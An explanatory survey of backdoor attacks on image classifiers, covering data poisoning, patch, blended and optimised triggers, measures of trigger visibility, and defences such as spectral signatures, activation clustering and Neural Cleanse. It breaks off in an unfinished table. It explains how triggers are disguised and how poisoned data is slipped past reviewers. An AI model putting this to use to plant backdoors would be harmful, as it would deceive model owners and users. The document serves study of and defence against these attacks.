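# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers: from visible patches to disguised triggers

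## What a backdoor in an image classifier is and how visibility is measured

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that makes the classifier give a label chosen by an attacker whenever an image contains a particular pattern or change. The pattern or change is called the trigger, and the attacker's chosen label is called the target label. The classifier works as its owner expects on all other images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) gives the example of a network that correctly classifies pictures of horses, dogs and cats unless a golden star appears in the picture, in which case it labels the picture "dog" whatever the animal.

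Researchers published the first backdoor attacks on deep neural networks in 2017. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding altered images to it. The early triggers were plainly visible patches on images with obviously wrong labels. Much of the later work disguises the poisoning by replacing the patch with faint noise, small warps, altered edges or colour shifts, and sometimes by using correct labels. Poisoning counts as disguised when its images, its labels or both look ordinary to a person who inspects them. A disguised backdoor can still leave measurable differences in the images, the labels, the values the network computes internally or its final weights.

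### How poisoned images teach a second rule

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, has images of 32×32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function *f* that turns such a list into one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, which are collectively denoted by θ in the formulas below.

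Training sets the weights. The training program feeds the network an image, compares the scores with the image's label and computes a loss *L*, a number that is large when the labelled class got a low score. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole collection like this many times over (200 times in a typical recent experiment). If some of the images are poisoned, the quantity that training tries to make small has two parts, as Guo and colleagues write it:

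$$\min_\theta \;\; \sum_{\text{clean } i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned } j} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_j),\, \tilde y_j\big)$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its label, and a tilde marks poisoned examples. Only the attacker knows which examples belong to which sum. The training program sums the same loss over all of them, as it would on clean data.

Suppose the poisoned images show cats, ships and trucks with a yellow square in one corner, all labeled "dog". The network lowers the first sum by learning what the ten classes look like. It lowers the second by learning that the yellow square always goes with "dog", since the rest of the image doesn't predict that label. A network with enough capacity can bring both sums close to zero by classifying images with the square as "dog" and all others by their contents. Ordinary photographs don't have the square, so the two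 rules rarely conflict, and learning the second barely reduces the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

### What the attacker controls

A data-only attacker can alter training data but does not run the training. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that developers gather much of their training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, so an outsider can put altered images online and wait for a web scraper to collect them.

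A training-control attacker also runs or alters the training. For example, a firm might pay a contractor to train its model. The contractor can change the loss function and training settings as well as the data, and delivers only the finished network. The firm never sees the training images, so an obvious patch in them won't give the contractor away. The same patch could expose a data-only attacker, whose images a reviewer may inspect.

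Published attacks differ in what access the attacker needs. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten attacks in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. Five need only poisoned data, four need control of the training, and one edits a finished model without training data. Partly because of these differences, they decline to rank the attacks by strength.

Backdoor attacks also differ in how the poisoned images are labelled. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the target label to images that show something else, like the ship marked "dog" above. A reviewer can spot the wrong label even if the trigger is invisible. In label-consistent poisoning, which many papers call clean-label, every poisoned image matches its label, so a reviewer sees real dogs under "dog". This is harder for the attacker, because a network that can already recognise the dog is less likely to learn the trigger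 as well. The attacker therefore needs some additional way to make the network learn it.

A poisoned image is an altered image in the training set, while a triggered image carries the trigger and is given to the finished model. The distinction matters when someone claims that a trigger is invisible, because the change can differ in strength between the two. In Narcissus, a label-consistent attack, Tajalli and colleagues measured the largest change to any colour value and found it three times as big in the triggered images as in the poisoned ones.

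### Counting an attack's success

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 5% means 2,500 poisoned images, and a rate of 0.3% means 150.

The share of the target class that 2,500 poisoned images make up depends on whether the attacker changes their labels. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. A dirty-label attacker who takes 2,500 images from the other nine classes and relabels them increases the target class to 7,500 images, a third of them poisoned. A label-consistent attacker must take all 2,500 from the target class and so alters half of it. In CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, each class is only 1% of the training set, so a label-consistent attack cannot reach 5%. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.7% of the training set, which is 70% of the target class. Some papers report the poisoning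 rate as a percentage of the whole training set and others as a percentage of the target class. A reader who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and a hundred on CIFAR-100.

Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary test images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from outside the target class that the model gives the target label. If the target label is "dog", a dog labeled "dog" doesn't show that the attack worked. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class for this reason, but the formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, averages over all test images. With ten equal classes and an accurate model, a trigger that had no effect would score about 10% by that formula.

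A successful backdoor combines a high ASR with a clean accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data, so testing only on ordinary images gives the model's owner no reason to suspect it. Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on clean CIFAR-10 and got 94.7% accuracy. With 2,500 poisoned images carrying a small pasted patch (the 2017 BadNets design), clean accuracy was 94.5% and the ASR was 100%. With only 150 poisoned images, the ASR was still 100% and clean accuracy was 94.7%.

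### Adversarial examples, which need no backdoor

An adversarial example is an image with a small, calculated change that makes a finished model err. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights. Here the attacker holds the weights fixed and moves the image, looking for a change δ that raises the loss as far as possible while no colour value moves by more than a budget ε:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

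The quickest way to get such a δ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers would increase the loss, then changes each number by ε in that direction: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, reduces any change that exceeds the budget. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a default budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on the scale of 0 to 1.

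An adversarial example exploits weaknesses that normal training left in an unaltered network, whereas a backdoor attacker first changes the network through its training and later shows it the trigger. Both adversarial perturbations and triggers can be tailored to one image or work on many, so that property does not distinguish them. Designers of backdoors have also used adversarial noise as a trigger.

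### Putting a number on visibility

Claims that a trigger is "invisible" usually come with a distance between the original image and the altered one. The simplest distances are calculated from the list of changes δ. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest change. The L1 norm, less common in this field, adds up the sizes of all the changes.

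PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, comes from image compression. For values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\,\log_{10}(\text{MSE}),$$

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared changes. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a closer match. Although it looks like a separate measure, for images of a given size and range it is the L2 norm on another scale, as *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) points out.

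Two very different changes to a 32×32 colour image can have the same MSE. Changing a 3×3 patch by 0.533 in each colour, more than half of the full range, alters 27 of the image's 3,072 numbers and gives an MSE of 27 × 0.533² / 3,072, or 0.0025. Changing every number in the image by 0.05, for example with red up and green and blue down, gives an MSE of 0.05², also 0.0025.

| Measure | 3×3 patch, changed by 0.533 | Shift of 0.05 everywhere |
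|---|---|---|
| Numbers changed | 27 of 3,072 | all 3,072 |
| L2 norm | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| PSNR | 26.0 dB | 26.0 dB |
| L∞ norm | 0.533 | 0.05 |
| L1 norm | 14.4 | 153.6 |

A person who looks at the first version sees a foreign object stuck onto the photograph. The second has a slight tint, which could pass for the work of a cheap camera. L2 and PSNR put the two level. By L∞ the patch is the larger change by a factor of almost eleven, and by L1 the tint is larger by the same factor. An attacker free to choose the measure could present either design as the subtler one. (The patch is realistic, by the way: for their pasted patch on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues report an L2 norm of 2.84 and a PSNR of 25.8 dB.)

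None of these norms accounts for what the picture shows. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples in which they overstate or understate how visible a change is. A slight rotation produces a large distance even though people barely notice it, while removing a few important edges can change what a person sees but produce only a small distance.

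Two further measures try to get closer to human sight. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Image Quality Assessment*, compares the two images in small windows. For windows *a* and *b* with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_ab,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)},$$

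where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The average over all windows is the score, and 1 means identical. A uniform shift leaves variances and covariance alone, so only the brightness term suffers. In a mid-grey window the tint above scores about 0.995, while a dark window that goes from 0.1 to 0.15 drops to about 0.92. SSIM is thus kinder to the tint than L1 is, at least in bright pictures. It copes less well when contents sit in slightly different places in the two images, a situation for which, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, nobody designed it.

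Zhang and colleagues proposed a measure of their own, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). It uses features, the numbers a network computes for an image in its inner layers. Both images go through a network that has already learned to classify photographs, and the measure compares their features layer by layer. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives the formula as

$$D(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\| w_l\odot(\hat F^l_{hw}-\hat F^l_{0,hw})\big\|_2^2 .$$

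One subtracts one image's features from the other's at each position (*h*, *w*) of layer *l*, scales each difference by a learned weight and squares the result. Averaging over the layer's H×W positions and adding up the layers gives the distance, which is 0 for identical images. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements in which people saw a small image and two distorted copies and picked the copy closer to the original. Features from trained networks predicted these choices much better than PSNR or SSIM. Features from an untrained network did far worse, so the advantage comes from training and not just from the network's layout.

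Liu and colleagues tested whether these measures predict what a person will notice in an attack. They implemented 20 attacks, both backdoors and adversarial examples, scored the images with 24 measures and collected about 30,000 judgements from computer science students. When the students saw the original and altered images side by side, the measures predicted this well. The rank correlation with the share of alterations noticed was 0.80 for L2, 0.78 for LPIPS and −0.82 for PSNR, which is negative because a high PSNR means a small change. When the students saw the altered image without its original, next to a few ordinary images from the same collection, the correlation fell to 0.64 for LPIPS, the best of the 24 measures, and to 0.57 for L2.

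For example, a photo filter in the style of Instagram changes nearly every pixel and had the worst PSNR of all the attacks tested. Students noticed it 98.6% of the time when they saw the filtered image next to the original, but flagged it in only 33% to 39% of cases without the original. Even those figures overstate its visibility, because students also flagged 12% to 24% of the untouched images in the same conditions. All the distances above require the original, which someone checking a training set scraped from the web seldom has.

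## Visible patches and blended images, 2017–2018

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who designed the first backdoor, had little reason to hide its trigger. *BadNets* assumes that the attacker controls training and that the customer tests the finished network only for its accuracy on held-out images.

### Pasted patches

Gu and colleagues picked training images at random, pasted a small pattern onto copies of them, gave the copies the label they wanted the trigger to produce, and trained the network on originals and copies together. Pasting replaces pixels outright. If *t* is an image holding the pattern and *m* is a mask, a grid with 1 where the pattern goes and 0 everywhere else, the altered image is

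$$\tilde x = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Nothing of the photograph remains under the mask, and nothing outside it changes. The training was otherwise ordinary, although in some runs they had to adjust settings such as the step size before the training error would settle.

They began with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small group of them in the bottom right corner, where ordinary MNIST images are always dark. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 pairings of a digit with a wrong label. At least 99.91% of the triggered digits got the attacker's label, and the error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points from a baseline of 0.5%. In a harder variant, the trigger made the network label every digit as the next one up, so that a triggered 3 became a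 4. This worked on 99.4% of triggered digits. To answer 4, the network must still recognise the 3, so the trigger does not just override the rest of the image. A poisoning rate of 10% was enough, which now looks high, since Tajalli and colleagues needed only 0.3% for a patch on CIFAR-10.

The next test used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings) and a network that first finds a sign in the scene and then classifies it. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and stuck to the lower part of the sign. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3% for the yellow-square network, 87.1% for the bomb network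 and 90.2% for the flower network, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. However, the bomb network recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the clean one, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

Gu and colleagues then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was one photograph of one sign, so it shows that a trigger pasted in by software can carry over to a physical object, but not how often. (They took the note off again afterwards and made sure that no cars were around.)

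Anyone who looked through the poisoned images would see a stop sign labeled "speed limit", with a bright square stuck on it. The square alone might pass for a prank or a repair, but the label is plainly wrong.

### Why a network learns a patch so readily

A network needs many layers to recognise a stop sign because the sign can be near or far, tilted, faded or half in shadow. The patch looks nearly the same every time, so a single filter (a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image) can respond strongly to it and weakly to everything else.

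Suppose some neuron has the output *v* > 0 when the patch is present and 0 when it is absent, and let *a* be the weight that connects this neuron to the score for the target label. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gives to the labelled class, a poisoned image contributes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1-p)\,v .$$

This derivative is negative for every poisoned image, and training moves weights against the derivative, so every poisoned image increases *a* until *p* is close to 1. An ordinary image has *v* = 0 and does not change *a*. Weights that respond to the rest of the picture do not move as steadily in one direction, because ordinary images of the same objects move them the other way.

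Gu and colleagues found that a few filters in the first layer of their digit networks appeared only to recognise the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because the patch appeared there at several sizes and angles. However, three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer (the last layer that works by sliding filters) fired only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons.

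Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor in the American network would survive transfer learning, a common way to adapt a trained network to a new task. They simulated a user who kept the convolutional layers and retrained the later layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish traffic signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network adapted from a clean American one. When the signs carried the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. The trigger still activated the neurons that detected it, but retraining had removed their link to any particular label, so the attacker could cause errors but not choose which ones. The 25% drop reported in the abstract of *BadNets* comes from a version of the experiment in which the attacker had first multiplied the input weights of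 those neurons by 20. This reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, which a careful user could notice.

### Blended images and tinted glasses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a data-only attacker who can add just a few images, knows neither the network nor the rest of the data, and wants the trigger to be hard to see. Instead of replacing pixels they mixed a pattern into the whole picture:

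$$\tilde x = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t .$$

The blend ratio α ranges from 0 (only the photograph) to 1 (only the pattern). Blending changes each colour value by at most α on a scale of 0 to 1. At α = 0.02, the largest possible change is about 5 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, less than the adversarial budget of 8 described earlier. At α = 0.2, it is 51 steps.

The attacker can also use different values of α for the poisoned and triggered images. Chen and colleagues kept the pattern faint in training, since a reviewer may inspect the training set closely, and made it stronger afterwards, when the system may process images with no person present. They tested this on face recognition, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people and two patterns: a Hello Kitty cartoon and random coloured noise. They counted a triggered face as a success only if the network classified it as the target person with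 a probability above 0.85.

| Pattern | α in poisoned images | Poisoned images | ASR at α = 0.1 | ASR at α = 0.2 | ASR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 577 | 28.0% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 99.97% |

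A fainter trigger is less effective unless the attacker adds more poisoned images. With 115 poisoned images, the cartoon at α = 0.1 has an ASR of about a third, and raising α to 0.2 more than doubles that rate. With 577, the faint cartoon reaches 93%. Training on a stronger trigger doesn't always help, though. A network trained on the noise at α = 0.1 responds to faint noise more often than one trained on it at 0.2, presumably because it didn't learn to rely on a strong signal.

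At α = 0.2, the Hello Kitty image is visible over the face like a watermark. Chen and colleagues judged from sample images that noise at the same strength is hard to notice. Even when the picture looks normal, it is still labeled as someone else. A reviewer would immediately notice a ship labeled "dog", but a reviewer who doesn't know the 1,283 people in a face dataset would have to compare the face with other pictures of the named person.

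Chen and colleagues stress that they needed only 115 poisoned images, about 0.02% of the 600,000 in the training set. But the average person in the set has fewer than 500 images, so 115 more make up roughly a fifth of the pictures under the target's name. With 1,154, the largest number they tried, poisoned images would outnumber an average target's real ones by more than two to one. Accuracy on clean images was 97.8% without poisoning. It stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images and fell as low as 95.6% with 1,154.

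Blending a pattern over the whole frame is awkward for somebody who has to walk up to a camera, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses. They pasted a picture of purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses onto faces, which is the masked replacement of BadNets with a more natural object. For the poisoned images they could also make the glasses faint by combining the two formulas:

$$\tilde x = (1-\alpha m)\odot x + \alpha\, m\odot t .$$

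When the glasses were blended into training images at α = 0.2 and shown fully opaque at test time, 57 poisoned images gave an ASR above 90% for medium or large purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% for large black frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisoned images, all the glasses passed 90%.

Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses. Five friends put on a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses, and each was photographed from five angles with each pair. Digitally edited images alone were not enough to make the attack work, so for each friend in turn, they poisoned the training set with the 20 real photographs of the other four plus a varying number of edited faces. With the sunglasses, the attack reached an ASR of 100% for two of the five friends after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100%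 for the other three even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, though after 80 poisoned images the ASR was at least 20% for every friend, meaning at least one of the five test photographs. The experiment shows that ordinary glasses can act as a trigger on a person whose face the attacker never put into the training set, but with only five photographs per test, the exact percentages mean little.

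How easily a network learns a pattern also depends on what it has already learned. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, a published face-recognition network, it took 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.7% with the cartoon, but only 11 to reach 99.9% with the noise. The fixed layers evidently responded differently to the noise than to faces. An attacker who knows the network could deliberately look for such a pattern.

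### A patch fitted to the network

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, describes an attacker who downloads a trained network, plants a backdoor in it without access to its training data, and puts the altered network back online. The team published the work as a Purdue University technical report in 2017 and presented it at a security conference in February 2018.

The attack starts from a shape, such as a square or a company logo, and from a neuron inside the network. It picks a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it, because the input can move such a neuron easily. Then it adjusts the pixels within the shape, step by step, to bring the neuron's output *h* as close as possible to a high value *c*:

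$$\min_t \;\big(c - h(m\odot t)\big)^2 .$$

The patch is made in the same way as an adversarial example, except that the method alters only the patch instead of a whole photograph and targets the activation of an inner neuron instead of the final score. In VGG-Face, the finished patch raised the chosen neuron's activation from 0 to 107, while the activation of a randomly picked neuron did not change.

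The attacker must then retrain part of the network to connect the excited neuron to the target label. Since the attacker has no training images, the attack makes a substitute for each person the network can recognise, by starting from an average face and adjusting it until the network confidently identifies it as that person. The substitutes seldom look like the real people, but training on them helps the network keep its original abilities. The attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on pairs of images, one without the patch and with its own label, the other with the patch and the target label. For VGG-Face, making the substitutes took 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days), generating the patch took 13 minutes, and retraining took under four hours.

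BadNets could use any square or flower as a trigger because Gu and colleagues trained the network on the full data, and it learned to detect the patch during training. The Trojaning attack instead designs the patch to activate a detector already in the network. Liu, Ma and colleagues report that an arbitrary logo hardly worked in their setting because it affected many neurons slightly but none strongly. Optimizing the patch to raise the target label's score directly also worked poorly. In one comparison, using images of people the network had been trained to recognize, that patch succeeded 18.7% of the time, while a patch optimized to activate an inner neuron succeeded 100% of the time.

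Like Chen and colleagues, they varied how visible the trigger was. An opaque patch over 7% of the image had an ASR of 98.8% on familiar faces. This fell to 86.8% at 30% transparency, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%. (An overview table in the same paper lists 95.5% for a 70% transparent patch, which is inconsistent with these figures.) The attack worked better on unfamiliar faces, with an ASR of 91% even at 70% transparency, probably because the network did not classify them confidently to begin with. Shrinking the patch to 4% of the image lowered accuracy on ordinary faces by 22.8 percentage points, while a patch of 10% did not lower it. Spreading the trigger over the whole image as a thin watermark reduced the ASR to 59.1%, because this network passes on only the strongest response from each region and the thin lines rarely produced it.

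A triggered image contains a visible small square or logo filled with mottled colours that resemble nothing in particular. The mislabelled images never leave the attacker's computer, so the network's new owner has no wrong labels to find.

### Size, position and colour

These early papers each used different networks, data and patches, so they don't show which property of a patch matters most. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, varied one property at a time. They pasted black, white or green squares in five positions, with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%, and repeated every run five times. The largest square covers 0.64% of the image, compared with 7% for the Trojaning patch. They started every network from weights already trained on other photographs and kept most of those weights fixed.

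Trigger size mattered more than the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 1%, enlarging a black square in the bottom right corner from 6% to 8% of the image width raised the ASR on ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. On MNIST, the ASR on AlexNet, an older and simpler network, stayed near 10% with the two smaller squares, about the same as for a trigger that has no effect. It reached up to 80% with the largest square.

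The best position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the corners did about equally well, and a small square in the middle did worse. On TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, only the middle worked well, and most squares in the corners had an ASR of around 0%. Abad and colleagues suspect that this has to do with where objects usually appear in these photographs. The effect of colour also depended on the surroundings. A black square in the corner of an MNIST image mostly failed, as expected on a black background, while a white one worked. This fits the account of patch learning above, in which the trigger must produce a response that ordinary images do not.

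The small squares also did much worse here than the pasted patch of Tajalli and colleagues. The fixed layers are a likely reason, because they prevent the network from learning a filter for the trigger. When Abad and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, the ASR was nearly 0%, and it rose sharply when they retrained the last three layers.

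## How visible triggers were found out, 2018–2019

A patch makes a good trigger because a network learns it easily and relies on it heavily, but defenders can measure that reliance. In 2018 and 2019, researchers published several methods for finding or removing backdoors and tested them mostly on the patches, glasses and logos used in the first attacks. Each method depends on a trace, meaning any measurable difference that a backdoor leaves in images, labels, features or weights.

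The choice of method depends on what the defender has. A firm that trains its own network on collected data can search the training set, but a customer who gets a finished network from a contractor can examine only the network or the images people later submit to it.

### Wrong labels

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) explains that an attacker might want correct labels because a competent classifier gives a wrong label a low probability, whether or not the image has a patch. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images in the usual way, with a small pattern and a changed label. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and computed its loss, −log *p*(label), on every image in the suspect set. A picture of a bird has a loss of 0.22 if the classifier gives its label, "bird", a probability of 0.8, while a truck labelled "bird"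 has a loss of 4.6 if the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.01.

Among the 300 images with the highest loss, Turner and colleagues found about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones. A random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 on average, so the filter found more than thirty times as many. It still missed about 80 poisoned images, and the other 280 or so it selected were ordinary images on which such a lightly trained classifier did badly. But an inspector who sees the same corner pattern on several mislabelled images has found the trigger and can search the rest of the set for it.

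The method needs a small set of trusted images, and it needs the labels to be wrong.

### Separated features

A backdoored network outputs "bird" for a real bird because of its wings and beak, and for a triggered plane labelled "bird" because of the trigger. The network's inner layers respond differently to these cues, so the two kinds of image should have different features.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this difference. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, backdoor included, and records the features *R*(*x*) of every training image from one of the later layers. For each label, the defender subtracts the average feature vector and finds the direction *v* along which the remaining vectors vary most (the top singular vector, in the language of linear algebra). Each image then gets an outlier score, its squared distance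 from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The direction of greatest variation needn't have anything to do with the poison. In an ordinary class of birds it might run from close-ups to distant specks. Tran and colleagues work out when it does point at the poison. Let a share ε of the images under one label be poisoned, let Σ_D and Σ_W be the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned features, and let Δ be the difference between the two averages. The covariance of the mixture is

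$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term adds variation along Δ and nowhere else. If it is large enough, *v* turns towards Δ and the poisoned images get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this happens when

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, ε is 1/11 and the averages must lie about 8σ apart. With 250 images the distance rises to about 11σ, so a smaller attack is harder to catch with certainty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the best constant.

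They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with single pixels, small X shapes and L shapes as triggers. Each attack took 250 or 500 images from one class, such as planes, and added them to another. Adding planes to the birds moved the average feature vector by only 8% of its length but raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along *v*, from 1,194 to 1,613. Labelling cars as cats raised that value from 1,017 to 1,884.

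The filter missed fewer poisoned images when the network had learned the trigger well. In one run with 250 poisoned images, the ASR was 74.2% and the filter missed 57 of them. In another, the ASR was 83.3% and it missed 24. In the ResNet runs with an ASR above 95%, it usually missed none and never more than five. Even the 57 missed images were too few to restore the backdoor. After retraining, the network gave the target label to 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The same procedure failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the pixels instead of the features, because ordinary photographs differ from one another far more than a small mark changes them.

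The defender must guess an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, and the method discards 1.5 times that number from every class. With a bound of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, including at least 125 clean images from the target class. This barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still uses the score, applying it to models of program code.

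Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for a second group of features instead of a list of outliers. They take the output of the last hidden layer for all images under one label and compress it to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, a standard way of re-expressing data as a few independent components. Then they divide the images into two clusters with *k*-means, which chooses the clusters so that the compressed features *z* lie as close as possible to their cluster's average *c*:

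$$\min_{C_1,C_2}\;\sum_{k=1}^{2}\;\sum_{i\in C_k}\|z_i-c_k\|^2 .$$

On MNIST with 10% of the data poisoned, this method separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on American traffic signs, where the poisoned images showed stop signs with a Post-it note and were labelled as speed limit signs.

However, *k*-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer three ways to decide whether one of them is poison:

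- Train a new network without the suspect cluster and let it classify the images in that cluster. Divide the number that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13 and clean ones 3.5 or more, so a threshold of 1 separated them all.
- Compare the sizes. With 15% poison, a class usually split 85 to 15, while clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. This breaks down when the attacker uses more poison: a warning-sign class with 30% poison split 71 to 29, much like a clean class.
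- Compute the silhouette score. For one image with average distance *a* to its own cluster and *b* to the other, it is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), and the score for the class is the average over all images. A high value means that two clusters fit well. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so the ranges overlap.

Retraining takes the most computation and was the most reliable. The silhouette score has done worse in later work too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that some sets of clean images scored as high as sets containing triggered ones.

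The average image of a suspicious cluster can show whether the cluster is poisoned. In the traffic-sign test, the average of the poisoned "speed limit" cluster was visibly a stop sign with a note on it. The defender can then correct the labels of those images and continue training. On an MNIST network with 33% poison, this cut the error over clean and poisoned digits together from about a third to at most 1.6% in any class, after 14 passes through the repaired images. Training from scratch took 80 passes through the whole set.

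Activation clustering needs no trusted images or estimate of the amount of poison, as long as less than half of the class is poisoned. However, the features of poisoned and clean images must separate. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues believe they do because the network must still tell stop signs from speed limits, so a stop sign with a trigger has features like those of other stop signs. This explanation applies only when the poisoned images are mislabeled. Guo and colleagues say that images with subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, separate poorly from clean ones, and *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found none of its poisoned images in most tests.

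### A small shortcut to one label

A customer who has a trained network but no training data can still measure how much of an image must change to produce a given label. Making a clean network label every photograph "dog" with the same alteration requires a large one, but if the network has a patch backdoor for that label, an alteration no larger than the patch is enough.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, presented in 2019, search for the smallest such alteration for every label in turn. They use the pasting formula of BadNets, but treat the mask *m* and the pattern *t* as unknowns:

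$$\min_{m,\,t}\;\sum_{x} L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t),\; y\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

The label under examination is *y*, and the sum runs over clean images. The first term pushes the classifier to label the altered images *y*. The second penalises the size of the mask, whose entries can take any value from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues adjust its weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the altered images are classified as *y*. The search is similar to the method for making adversarial examples, but one alteration must work on all images, and the penalty is on its area.

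The result is one mask size per label. To decide whether a size is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues take the median of all sizes and the distance of each size from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), and the anomaly index of a label with mask size *s* is

$$\text{index} = \frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}} .$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 marks a label as backdoored only if the label's mask is smaller than the median.

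The following mask sizes are invented to show the calculation for a network with ten classes.

| Class | Mask size (invented) | Distance from median | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
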